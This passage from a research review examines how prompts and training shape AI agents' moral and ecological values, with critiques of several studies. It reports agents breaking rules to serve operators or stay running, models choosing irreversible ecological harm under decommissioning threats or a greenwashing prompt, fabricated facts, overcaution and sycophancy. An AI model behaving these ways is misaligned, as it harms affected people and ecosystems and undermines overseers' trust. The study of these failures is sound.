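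In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models, in about two and a half exchanges on average, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the utilitarian model had a higher average utilitarian inclination than the other group, by almost one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.98). Two weeks later, d was still 0.73. The other group had the higher deontological inclination, with a d of 0.90 right after the discussions and 0.53 two weeks later.

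Most of the first gap came from a shift in the utilitarian model's group, whose average utilitarian inclination rose from −0.24 to 0.60 on a standardised scale. The average in the deontological model's group went from −0.18 to −0.34, which was not a significant change. The deontological inclination of the utilitarian model's group did not change, so the model's arguments seem to have made people care more about outcomes without making them care less about harm.

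This experiment had no neutral control group, so it is unknown how far an ordinary GPT-4o would have moved people. Practice with the dilemmas is unlikely to explain the results, because it should have moved both groups in the same direction. The researchers interpret the lasting effect as a sign that participants had internalised the arguments. But the last session used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may simply have remembered their earlier conclusions.

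The second experiment, with 274 people in the United States, added a group that judged the dilemmas without any model. Compared with this group, people who had talked to the utilitarian model had a higher utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67) and about the same deontological inclination. The deontological model raised deontological inclination (d = 0.77) and this time also lowered utilitarian inclination (d = −0.75). The control group talked to no model, so the effect of an unmodified GPT-4o remains unknown.

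Participants then rated 11 new policies that their local government might adopt, including abortion rights, limits on gun ownership, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. A statistical analysis estimated how much each model changed support for the policies by shifting participants' moral inclinations. The deontological model raised deontological inclination, which lowered the intention to vote for all 11 policies and agreement with ten of them. The largest drop in agreement was about half a point on a seven-point scale, for abortion rights. The utilitarian model had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

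The researchers had predicted both results. They expected people with a stronger deontological inclination to avoid endorsing anything that might violate a moral value, and so to favour the status quo. Since every policy was new, the experiment can't separate moral principle from a preference for the status quo. For the utilitarian model, they reasoned that people who care more about outcomes still disagree about what the outcomes will be. Agents with a utilitarian prompt can also disagree about this.

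### Utilitarian agents with tools

An agent told to be utilitarian may use that instruction to justify breaking rules. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this in 16 simulated workplace scenarios from software, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance. In each scenario, the agent could break a rule to serve its operator's interest or to keep itself running. In one healthcare scenario, the clinic profits from surgery that the patient doesn't need. The agent had three tools that complied with the rules and three that violated them, and one tool of each kind ended the task. The misalignment rate is the share of runs that ended with the violating tool.

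The researchers then added an ethical module to the system prompt of one model, Qwen3-235B. The utilitarian module told it to maximise overall utility and welfare, "even if this requires flexibility in rule enforcement". The deontological module told it to follow established rules strictly, whatever the outcome. A virtue module recommended loyalty, reliability and obedience. The table gives the misalignment rates from the main experiment and an earlier one. When the agent tried to use a tool whose use counted as a violation, the simulated environment in the main experiment warned it but let it proceed, while the environment in the earlier experiment blocked the attempt.

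| Ethical module | Violations bring warnings | Environment blocks violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 79.7% |
| Utilitarian | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| Deontological | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Virtue | 92.9% | 69.9% |

The utilitarian module therefore produced the worst behaviour in one experiment and the best in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent weighing costs and benefits finds compliance worthwhile when the environment resists, and finds excuses when it doesn't. This is plausible, but the baselines vary too much to establish it. Under nominally the same condition (high stakes, an explicit goal, warnings and no module), Qwen3-235B had a rate of 70.3% in the main analysis of prompts, 90.8% in the earlier experiment and 86.4% in the comparison of models. If each figure comes from 400 runs, as in the comparison of models, chance would rarely move it by more than about six points,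 so something in the set-up probably differed.

The wording of the prompts also makes it hard to attribute the result to utilitarianism. The utilitarian module explicitly permits flexibility about rules, and another part of the same prompt tells the agent to satisfy its operator's interests unconditionally, bypassing restrictions if necessary. An agent could combine the two instructions without considering anyone else's welfare. Softening the operator's goal, with no ethical module, cut the rate from 70.3% to 44.2%, far more than the deontological module did.

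Several of the scenarios look congruent in the process-dissociation sense. Needless surgery breaks medical guidelines and also leaves the patient worse off, so a stronger concern for total welfare should make an agent refuse more often. The jump to 98.7% is therefore better evidence of a weakened aversion to breaking rules than of utilitarian reasoning. It also comes from a single model. Without a module, misalignment rates ranged from 22.4% for GPT-5.1 to 98.2% for Gemini-3-Flash, and the module might affect a model at the lower end quite differently.

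### Consistency within one theory

A utilitarian agent should give the same ruling when someone rewords a case without changing its consequences. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions of this kind in three small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They wrote four scenarios, such as a library manager's choice between busy branches and small ones. For each scenario they wrote nine questions, three based on utilitarianism, three on deontology and three on virtue ethics, without naming the theories. With the help of Gemini and human annotators, they translated the answers into modal logic, which can express what is obligatory or permissible, and checked each pair for conflict.

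Across the three models, 7 of the 36 pairs of utilitarian answers (19%) conflicted, compared with 9 of 36 (25%) for deontology. The highest conflict rate the paper reports, 78%, is for deontological questions about lying to a mother with dementia.

The utilitarian figure is hard to interpret because the questions changed the facts about welfare as well as the wording, and a good utilitarian would change its ruling when those facts changed. In one library question, funding small rural branches would produce a surge in marginal utility. In another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. Llama's first answer implied that the small branches had to get the money, while its second allowed that favouring the busy branches might be justified. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a contradiction, though they also suggest that shifts in the implied utilities may have caused such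 changes.

Each model also answered each question only once. Two answers to an identical question might have conflicted too, so it is unclear how much of the inconsistency came from the wording. Because the questions never named or assigned a theory, the result is weak evidence about how an agent would behave when its system prompt does.

### Writing the values as a utility function

Economists have a stricter way to specify values, which is to write down a utility function and work out what an agent with that function would do. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o on two such functions. *Homo economicus* maximises its own expected payoff. *Homo moralis* also considers what it would receive if everybody acted as it does, an idea that comes from Kant:

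u = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what the other player will probably do) + κ × (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

The weight κ runs from 0, which is pure self-interest, up towards 1. Lu and colleagues set it at 0.5.

Lu and colleagues generated the training examples from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. In one example, both players get 81 points if they cooperate and 38 if they both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 90 and leaves the other with 34. A self-interested player, or *Homo economicus*, always defects when moving second, since 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. When moving first, its best choice depends on how it expects the other player to respond. Lu and colleagues took these expectations from an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger, whose participants expected, on average, that 28% of others would return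 cooperation and 11% would cooperate after a defection. *Homo economicus* therefore cooperates when moving first, because it expects about 47 points from cooperating (0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34) and about 44 from defecting.

*Homo moralis* has to consider what happens if both players follow the same plan. If both cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second, one gets 34 and the other 90, an average of 62. If both return cooperation, each gets 81. This difference outweighs the nine points available from defecting, so *homo moralis* returns cooperation. It still defects after a defection, because that situation never arises when both players follow its plan, so its choice there depends only on self-interest.

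A utilitarian would play differently from both. After a defection, cooperating gives the two players 34 + 90 = 124 points in total, while defecting gives them 76. The utilitarian therefore cooperates, although it would get four more points itself by defecting. *Homo moralis* is therefore moral but not utilitarian. Lu and colleagues did not train an agent to maximise the sum of payoffs.

Before training, the researchers prompted GPT-4o either to be purely self-interested or to balance self-interest against what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The table shows how often each version cooperated, averaged over six sets of payoffs, alongside Van Leeuwen and Alger's results for people.

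| Player | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, no value prompt | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, self-interested prompt | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, moral prompt | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Trained as *homo economicus* | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained as *homo moralis* | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The self-interested prompt did not make the model play selfishly. A player who moves second always earns more by defecting, but the prompted model always cooperated when the first player did, and also cooperated after a third of defections. The moral prompt hardly changed GPT-4o's behaviour, which was already close to that of *homo moralis* in this game. Training on 400 worked examples for each type made the two agents differ as the theory predicts.

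The advantage of training was smaller in games outside the training data. In a trust game, the trained *homo economicus* returned money 55% of the time, although keeping it paid more. In an ultimatum game, where a player can accept or reject a proposed split, it rejected the least generous offer in every run and got 10 points instead of 15. Lu and colleagues also estimated κ from each agent's choices across all the games. The estimate was 0.41 for the trained *homo moralis*, close to its target of 0.5, but 0.17 for *homo economicus*, whose target was zero.

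The comparison also favours training in two ways. The prompts described the values in words, with no formula or method of calculation, whereas the training examples contained full solutions. The researchers also limited answers to 20 characters, so the prompted GPT-4o could not write out its reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, small models trained to reason before answering, played almost exactly like *homo economicus* with no special prompt or training. A fairer test would put the utility function in the system prompt of a current reasoning model and let it calculate.

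Other researchers have trained models on moral theories expressed in words. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a target theory. The utilitarian and deontological versions shifted towards their theories on unfamiliar dilemmas. The deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657, then declined with further training. Training in virtue ethics brought no improvement. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) started from written constitutions, including a consequentialist one based on Bentham and Mill. It revised a model's answers to fit the constitution, then used the revised answers as training examples.

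### From utilitarian arguments to welfare

A utilitarian verdict is weak evidence that an agent is utilitarian. Lu and colleagues trained one agent to be purely self-interested and another to be moral, then gave them a dilemma about a self-driving car that must either kill its passenger or hit ten pedestrians. Both agents, and GPT-4o without that training, judged in every run that sacrificing the passenger was the moral choice.

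The difference in the agents' training showed only when they were asked whether they themselves would buy a car that saves the most lives. The self-interested agent rated its willingness at 20 out of 100 when the passenger was a family member and 87.5 when the passenger was a coworker. The moral agent's ratings were about 66 and 67.

Such dilemmas also present the consequences as certain. The car will kill one person or ten, and there is no third option. In real decisions, someone has to estimate the consequences. A utilitarian prompt tells the agent how to use those estimates but doesn't supply them.

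The marsh case shows how much an agent's ruling depends on its estimate of the flood risk. With the invented figures used earlier, the homes add 900 units of welfare a year, and draining the marsh removes an expected 800 because it raises the yearly chance of a flood by two percentage points. The plan breaks even at 2.25 points. If the agent estimates the added risk at three points, the expected loss is 1,200 units and it should refuse. Two agents with the same prompt could therefore give opposite rulings, each supported by a valid utilitarian argument, and at least one ruling would reduce total welfare.

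A developer can test part of this by changing only the flood risk in the file. An agent that follows the prompt should approve the plan when the risk is below 2.25 points and refuse it when the risk is higher. If it gives the same ruling at 1 point and at 4 points, its talk of welfare isn't guiding the decision. Passing this test shows that the agent uses the estimates it receives. To find out whether it can produce good ones, the developer would have to remove the figure, ask the agent to estimate the risk from maps and rainfall records, and compare its answer with a hydrologist's. Even an agent that passed both tests could miss a better plan, such as building the 900 homes on dry land, if the file asked only for approval or refusal.

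## What do agents do when given ecological values?

Researchers have to measure the effect of an ecological prompt against what the model does without one. This matters especially for environmental questions, because most current models give fairly pro-environmental answers without such a prompt.

### What models favour by default

*Greener Than Humans?* asked 31 models about 17 statements from a long-running German survey of environmental awareness. The survey's 2024 round covered a representative sample of 2,552 adults. Seven of the statements concern feelings, such as worry about the environment that future generations will inherit. The other ten concern judgements, such as whether we need more economic growth even if it harms the environment. Each group yields a score from 0 to 10.

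Nineteen of the models scored above the German average on both feelings and judgements, and only four scored below it on both. The differences are modest, though. Scores fell between about 6 and 10, and 22 models were within one standard deviation of the German average, as are about two thirds of Germans. A typical model answers like a German who is somewhat greener than average. Neither size nor country of origin predicted a model's scores, although both Grok models were among the six lowest.

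The score for feelings is hard to interpret and measures only agreement with green statements. The prompt told each model to evaluate statements by the best information available to it and to reply with a single number. A model has no information that can settle whether "it worries me" is true of a language model, so it may have judged whether worry is reasonable instead.

The models' answers were less green when the questions were about money. Most models gave 50 to 200 euros as the right price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, while the German Environment Agency estimates the climate damage at 300 euros. Eleven models gave about 100 euros or less, close to the price of European emission permits, which averaged 73 euros at auction in 2025. Some valuations were also unstable. One model's answer about how much to invest in preserving ecosystems could change by orders of magnitude depending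 on whether the question mentioned billions or trillions. A short ecological prompt doesn't specify how much income to give up to preserve a marsh, and the models' default valuations are a poor substitute for that instruction.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* asked eight models a question close to the marsh case: whose interests should come first in decisions about land use, resource extraction or environmental policy? In the human-centred answer, nature has only instrumental value. In the life-centred answer, all living beings have inherent value, and the interests of the biosphere count alongside those of people. The life-centred answer doesn't put nature first, and even someone who cares mainly about people but thinks that animals count a little would have to choose it. On a related question, all eight models preferred harmony with nature to mastering it or submitting to it.

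Roles unrelated to nature shifted these answers. Under the tax-accountant prompt, the shift towards the human-centred answer was among the five largest in a survey with 119 possible positions, and so was the shift under a version in which the accountant helps clients evade taxes. Giving an ecological agent a job title might therefore weaken the value that the rest of the prompt assigns.

The same study also tested a 171-word prompt that states an outlook without assigning a role. The prompt sets out four principles: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. It moved more than half of the positions, and one of the largest shifts was towards the view that nature has some form of awareness or purpose. However, holding that view doesn't determine how the model would rank a marsh against 900 homes.

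### Job titles and users' opinions

*Greener Than Humans?* tested how easily prompts could change the German survey scores of Grok 4.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts used six professional roles, including the chief financial officer (CFO) of a large corporation, an employee of an environmental and social justice group, and an economically liberal politician. One set assigned the role to the model, and another attributed it to the user ("I am the CFO of a large corporation."). The second set tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to adjust its answers to the user's apparent views.

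The researchers treated each pair of scores as a point on a plane and measured how far a role moved it:

d = √((F_role − F_default)² + (J_role − J_default)²)

F is the score for feelings and J the score for judgements. A model that drops from 8 to 7 on both has moved by 1.4. The table gives the average over the six roles.

| Model | Role assigned to the model | Role claimed by the user |
|---|---|---|
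| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

These distances don't show direction, so a large one doesn't mean that a model is easy to make greener. The role of environmental group employee raised both scores in all three models, while the politician role tended to lower them. The CFO and start-up founder roles stayed closer to the default but often scored as less green. Because the default scores are already high, a role can lower them further than it can raise them.

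Claude's answers shifted more when the user claimed a role than when the system prompt assigned one. This is a practical problem for an agent with an assigned value, because a user who mentions being a CFO hasn't asked for a CFO's opinions. The authority's ecological agent might rule differently if a user mentions being a builder. The study never paired an ecological system prompt with a user who held opposing views, so its results don't show which would have more influence.

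The researchers also described five environmental attitudes that the survey had identified in the German population. One description, that "protecting the environment and climate must take priority over economic growth", comes close to a ranked ecological value. However, the researchers worded all five as the user's own opinions, so a model that gave greener answers might have adopted the value, guessed what the user would answer, or tried to please the user. The models' answers were also far from the position of the matching group of Germans, with an average distance of 1.95 for Grok, the closest of the three, and more than 2.2 for the others. The two descriptions of people opposed to environmental policy lowered the score for feelings but not always the score for judgements.

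### A policy game with four stakeholders

Surveys ask for opinions, whereas a game requires a choice that has consequences for the player. Manoranjan and Gaikwad built a game in which each of four agents picks one of two actions:

| Player | Green action | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialist | Produce cleanly | Pollute |
| Government | Regulate | Leave things as they are |
| Environmental activist | Campaign | Save resources |
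| Citizen | Support green products | Buy cheap goods |

The outcome is a Green Transition if every player takes the green action and a Tragedy of the Commons if every player takes the alternative. "Tragedy of the Commons" is the standard name for a situation in which individually profitable choices damage a resource that everyone shares.

The researchers judged each result by whether it was a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own:

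u_i(a_i*, a_−i*) ≥ u_i(a_i, a_−i*)

Here u_i is the payoff to player i, a_i* is that player's choice, a_−i* is the other three players' choices, and a_i is any action player i could have taken instead. The condition must hold for all four players. In a scenario about a debt crisis, for example, the industrialist gets 15 points for polluting when everyone else takes the alternative action, and would get −0.5 for producing cleanly. If the other three choose the green action, polluting earns 9.5 points and clean production earns 3. The industrialist can never gain by switching to clean production, so no equilibrium of that game includes it.

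The study calls 41 of its 53 scenarios green-dominant, meaning that the Green Transition was an equilibrium and the Tragedy was not. One of these has a global carbon tax of 200 dollars a tonne that wipes out the profits from polluting. In the other 12, called tragedy-dominant, only the Tragedy was an equilibrium. One of these has a trade embargo that cuts off the parts needed for clean production. The researchers chose the equilibrium first, built payoffs to match and then wrote a story around them, with help from GPT-5.

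The agents played under four conditions, with or without a persona and with or without being shown the payoff table. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. In each round, one model played all four roles in separate prompts, and no agent saw what the others chose. Each model played every scenario five times under each condition. The results table shows how often the four choices formed an equilibrium.

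| Scenarios and model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-dominant: Llama-8B | 100% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Green-dominant: Mistral-7B | 100% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Green-dominant: Qwen-7B | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Green-dominant: Qwen-32B | 89.3% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Tragedy-dominant: Llama-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
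| Tragedy-dominant: Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tragedy-dominant: Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| Tragedy-dominant: Qwen-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |

Agents with personas almost never reached an equilibrium in the tragedy-dominant scenarios, even when they could see the payoffs. Only the Qwen models regularly reached one, and only when they had no personas and could see the payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress attention to incentives and bias groups towards the Green Transition, which made up over 99% of the equilibria reached with personas.

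That last figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The Tragedy can't be an equilibrium in a green-dominant scenario, and agents with personas reached hardly any equilibria in the other scenarios, so nearly all the equilibria they reached were bound to be green. A better measure is how often all four agents acted green in the tragedy-dominant scenarios. When the payoffs were hidden, this happened in 28% to 58% of rounds with personas, depending on the model, and in 15% to 27% without them. When the agents saw the payoffs, it never happened in either condition. The personas did make groups greener, but once the payoffs were shown, groups with personas made a mixture of green and selfish choices.

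The results for the green-dominant scenarios also fit poorly with the idea that agents without personas simply follow their incentives. Without personas, Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium in 96.1% of rounds when the payoffs were hidden but in only 16.6% when they were visible. Going green was stable in these scenarios, so a player who used the payoff table well should have reached equilibrium easily. With personas and visible payoffs, the same model reached equilibrium in 74.6% of rounds.

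One possible explanation is that the calculation was too hard. The table lists 16 outcomes, and the agents had to reason and answer within 256 tokens, about 200 words. In one published answer, Llama-8B compared the highest and the average payoff of each action, which is not how to find an equilibrium. Some games may also have other equilibria, and agents that can't communicate could aim for different ones.

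The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. The condition without personas was not a neutral baseline for the stakeholder personas, because its prompt told the agent that it was a player in a strategic game and should choose according to the payoffs. That description might itself encourage selfish play.

Two of the paper's tables conflict over what the Qwen models did when they reached an equilibrium. One labels every equilibrium in a tragedy-dominant scenario as a Tragedy of the Commons. The other records no round in which all four agents took the selfish action, even though Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium in 54 of the 60 rounds where its agents had no personas and could see the payoffs. The 65% and 90% figures are therefore more reliable as rates of equilibrium than as rates of tragedy.

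The main limitation for ecological values is that the personas describe stakeholders, and only the activist has a clearly environmental aim. The industrialist prefers profitability and flexibility and worries about scandals. Yet in a scenario with 20% unemployment and suspended regulation, Qwen-7B's industrialist chose clean production and cited corporate responsibility. Its persona doesn't mention corporate responsibility, so that concern probably came from the model's defaults. The game shows what agents do when a prompt leaves room for those defaults, but none of its agents was instructed to put nature first.

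The results also depend on how the persona is written. The study tested seven versions, from a bare role label to a crude stereotype. With the payoffs unchanged, each scenario produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes across the seven versions, and some produced five. All four models are small or old by current standards. Each game also lasted only one round, which leaves out the reasons for restraint that an industrialist has when expecting to face the same government next year.

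### Prompts and payoffs on the Amu Darya

The study by Shi and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion, since payoffs shaped behaviour more than system prompts did. It simulates irrigation and fishing along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Each year, every farmer decides how many fields to irrigate. Farmers upstream take water first, which leaves less for crops downstream and for the lake at the river's end. The farmers also earn money by catching the lake's fish, which need enough inflow to breed. The simulation runs for 100 years, long enough for overuse to harm the farmers who cause it.

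In one version, a language model plays each farmer, and the system prompt gives it a rational, an altruistic or a balanced profile. The researchers repeated this with three models. In the other version, they changed the farmers' incentives rather than their motives, using Pigouvian taxes, which charge people for the harm their actions do to others. Under such a tax, an upstream farmer who cares about nobody else still has a reason to irrigate fewer fields.

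The greater effect of the taxes is consistent with the policy game, because the payoffs worked through a different mechanism. In the version with taxes, an expert refines the payoff functions and a conventional algorithm computes the equilibrium, so the software makes the simulated farmers respond to incentives. For the prompted farmers, a language model turned a profile into a number of fields. The result is useful for building simulations in which incentives matter, but it doesn't establish that a language model gives more weight to payoffs than to its assigned values.

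The profiles weren't ecological either. An altruistic farmer who leaves water for neighbours downstream helps the lake only as a side effect. An ecological profile would have to make the agent value the fish themselves, including those nobody will ever catch. Testing such a profile would require a year in which the neighbours have enough water and the lake does not.

### Ecological concern under pressure

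An agent may favour nature only when doing so is easy. Northen and Wang tested this with a "pressure ladder" of 40 operational decisions, each repeated at six levels of pressure. Each decision has at least one option that is good for all sides and at least one that does irreversible harm for a short-term gain. They keep the texts secret to keep them out of training data. In a version of the marsh case, the file might contain only a request for a decision at the lowest level. Higher levels could add a target for new homes, then make that target the only measure of success, then add a threat to decommission the agent if it misses the target. The fifth level adds an instruction to ignore side effects, and the last applies the maximum pressure.

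The score uses the 22 decisions in which the harm is irreversible. The breaking rate is the share of these in which the model picks the harmful option. For Qwen3-30B, an open model with no value prompt, the six rates were 0, 0, 0.091, 0.136, 0.636 and 0.773. The researchers summarise them as the area under the curve that joins the six points, divided by the length of the ladder. Each of the five gaps between levels contributes the average of the rates at its two ends, so the first and last rates count half:

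Area = (0/2 + 0 + 0.091 + 0.136 + 0.636 + 0.773/2) / 5 = 1.25 / 5 = 0.250

A model that never chose the harmful option would score 0, and one that always did would score 1. Because the score is an average, it doesn't show how harmful choices are distributed across levels. Qwen3-30B chose the harmful option in 36 of 132 decisions, and 31 of those were at the top two levels. A model that chose it in a quarter of the decisions at every level would get almost the same score, despite behaving very differently as an adviser.

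When Northen and Wang added the greenwashing prompt, which calls for green language but profit-driven decisions, the area rose from 0.250 to 0.973. Even at the lowest level, which applies no pressure, the model chose irreversible harm in 91% of decisions, up from none.

This shows that a few sentences can remove a model's default concern for the environment. The study didn't test whether a few sentences can also create such concern, because it had no sincere ecological prompt. Its "sincere" condition is the ladder with no added prompt. A further test could give the same model an instruction such as "Give weight to living things and ecosystems for their own sake" and apply the same six levels of pressure. The model might follow the instruction through the sixth level, or it might stop at the fifth, as it did with its default concern.

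Without a value prompt, the 21 models that Northen and Wang tested through an API scored from 0 to 0.927 when allowed to reason before answering. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 0. Eleven of the 21 gave a usable rating of their own concern for people, nature and AI, and six of these acted considerably worse than their ratings implied, another case of the value-action gap. An ecological prompt could greatly improve the behaviour of a model near the top of the range, but this test could not measure any improvement in one that already scores 0. The researchers warn that Claude models helped to write the scenarios, which may favour models from the same family.

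### Training the values in

The alternative to prompting is training. Northen and Wang trained three versions of Qwen3-30B on the same documents, with a different training intensity for each. The table gives the area for each version without a prompt and with the greenwashing prompt.

| Version of Qwen3-30B | No value prompt | Greenwashing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.250 | 0.973 |
| Lightest training | 0.004 | 0.068 |
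| Medium training | 0.027 | 0.309 |
| Heaviest training | 0.086 | 0.595 |

All three did better than the untrained model in both conditions, and the lightest training produced the most robust version. Every version also went ahead in 16 extra cases where that was the right choice, such as dealing with crop pests, so the training hadn't made them refuse everything.

The order of the three versions is less certain than the gap between trained and untrained models. Each figure comes from a single run, with only 22 scored decisions at each level. Without a value prompt, the lightest version made one harmful choice in 132, the medium version five and the heaviest 13. The score also depends on the software version. Rerunning the untrained model with a newer release of the library that runs it lowered the area from 0.250 to 0.196, a change two thirds the size of the difference between the lightest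 and heaviest versions. But the same order appeared when the models answered in free text and when they had the greenwashing prompt, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Neither problem casts doubt on the main effect of that prompt on the untrained model, which was about 13 times as large as the change from the software.

*Teach reality, not ethics* (Northen and Wang, 2026) describes the training documents and extends the test to more models. The documents recount real cases, mostly from scientific papers, in which people and ecosystems depend on each other or in which someone destroyed something before its worth was known. They also teach that AI depends on nature as a source of solutions in fields such as materials and energy. They contain no instructions to value nature. This ecological orientation is instrumental, meaning that nature matters because the welfare of others depends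 on it. A model could learn all of this and still give no weight to saving a bird that is of no use to anyone.

The second test was a grid of 300 decisions in which a model split a quota between a harmful source and a harmless one. The table shows results from this test and the pressure ladder for five open models.

| Model | Harmful decisions on the grid | Area on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 → 0 | 0.545 → 0.236 |
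| Qwen3.6-27B | 105 → 3 | 0.555 → 0.059 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 → 0 | 0.209 → 0.045 |
| Phi-4 | 52 → 6 | 0.418 → 0.373 |
| Qwen3-30B | 109 → 85 | 0.250 → 0.004 |

The two tests can give very different results for the same model. After training, Phi-4 looks very different on the grid but almost the same on the ladder, while Qwen3-30B shows the reverse. Llama made no harmful decisions on the grid after training, but it still chose irreversible harm in 64% of decisions at each of the ladder's top two levels. A developer's claim that training has given a model ecological values therefore depends on which test they used.

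To test whether any additional training text would have helped, the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on either the ecological documents or control documents of similar length and style that left out living systems. They tested it on 40 scenarios that invited it to sacrifice one party. The model found the option that sacrificed no one in 55% of scenarios before this training, 82.5% after training on the ecological documents, and 42.5% after training on the control documents. This is good evidence that the content matters, though it comes from one small model and one run.

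Another worry is that an agent with ecological values might sacrifice people. In one scenario in the grid, children will go hungry that night unless the model draws its full quota from an ecologically damaging source. Every trained model whose results the paper reports for this scenario fed the children at every level of pressure, as did the untrained models. The training documents never present human hardship as a good outcome, so the result applies to this particular kind of ecological concern. An ecocentric prompt that ranks ecosystems above everything else could produce a different result, but neither paper tests such a prompt.

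In the most realistic experiment, Qwen3.6-27B played a risk analyst deciding whether to approve finance for building and development projects, and answered in free text. Of the 47 proposals, 27 would do serious and lasting ecological damage for a modest gain. The proposals never named the harm. They described only what a visitor would see, such as black, spongy ground that shakes underfoot, so the model had to recognise peat for itself. It wrote three memos on each proposal in each condition. For the 27 damaging proposals, the table shows the share of memos in which the model declined finance.

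| Condition | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 99% | 74% |
| Threat of decommissioning | 16% | 72% |
| Maximum pressure | 35% | 70% |
| Threat of decommissioning and greenwashing prompt | 4% | 53% |

Without pressure, the untrained model was stricter than the trained one, so it could recognise the harm. Its memos show why it changed its decisions under pressure. Asked to finance a trawler to fish an undersea bank covered in what it recognised as probable deep-sea coral, it called the ecological concern "irrelevant to our current operational mandate" and approved the loan. Of its 121 approvals under the two kinds of pressure, 101 cited the mandate or the threat to shut it down. Under the same conditions, the trained model approved finance in 47 of its 162 memos and gave such a reason in nine.

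The training had drawbacks. The trained model invented facts about a case, such as species names or consultations that never took place, in about a quarter of the responses the researchers judged, compared with one in six for the untrained model. It was also overcautious about three times as often on proposals that deserved approval or conditional approval. When asked in a separate task to write in favour of a project, it argued back no more than the untrained model. The loan experiment did not use the control documents, so other kinds of extra training might have produced some of the same resistance.

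These results don't show whether training works better than prompting. The greenwashing prompt tests what happens when somebody else controls the system prompt and wants to remove the ecological concern. Training has a clear advantage there, because that person can replace a prompt but can't easily change the weights. That advantage matters less to a regional authority that writes its own prompts. The untrained analyst recognised the damage in almost every case but gave way because its instructions put the financing target first. A one-sentence instruction to put the ecosystem first might have been enough to stop it from giving way, but no such instruction was tested.

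## Do prompted values last through long conversations?

An agent may have to apply a single system prompt for hours. At a public hearing about the marsh, the authority's ecological agent might summarise reports, answer objections and draft conditions across a hundred messages before it rules. Even if it put nature first in its opening reply, it may no longer do so by the time it makes the ruling.

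### The first measurements

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of one chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each sending one message per round. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. Afterwards, the researchers returned to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and had the chatbot answer it. A short program scored the answer, for example by estimating how much of it was French. The test questions never entered the conversation, so they couldn't remind the chatbot of its instructions.

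Averaged over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt significantly less within eight rounds. It also began to follow the prompt of the agent it was talking to, a form of convergence between agents. GPT-3.5 Turbo also drifted from its prompt. The 100 prompts covered instructions such as which language to use, how to format answers and which facts to remember, so the result concerns instructions in general more than values.

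In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested values directly. They had 21 models play 60 Tolkien characters or 50 real-world figures, and gave each character the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire after a short chat about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. These topics shouldn't affect a character's values, so the answers should be the same after each chat.

The researchers measured two kinds of stability across conversation topics, both as correlations. Rank-order stability is high when characters keep their order on a value. If Gandalf scores above Saruman on benevolence after a chat about chess, he should also do so after a chat about poetry. Ipsative stability is high when a character keeps its own values in the same order. The best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had a rank-order stability of 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real-world figures.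 In a study of people, the correlation was higher, at 0.66, even though their values were measured eight years apart, at ages 20 and 28.

Kovač and colleagues tested personas in longer conversations only with Mixtral playing the 60 Tolkien characters. Rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43, and had almost stopped falling by message 35. Ipsative stability stayed high throughout, so each character kept a steady set of priorities, but the characters' priorities became more and more alike. When characters have nearly identical scores, tiny differences decide their order, and the rank-order correlation drops.

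### Why a prompt may lose its force

Li and colleagues proposed an explanation based on how a transformer, the standard design for language models, reads its input. Each time the model adds a token (a word or piece of a word), components called attention heads assign a weight to every earlier token, and each head draws information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights in a head always sum to 1. The share that goes to the system prompt is:

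π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,s)

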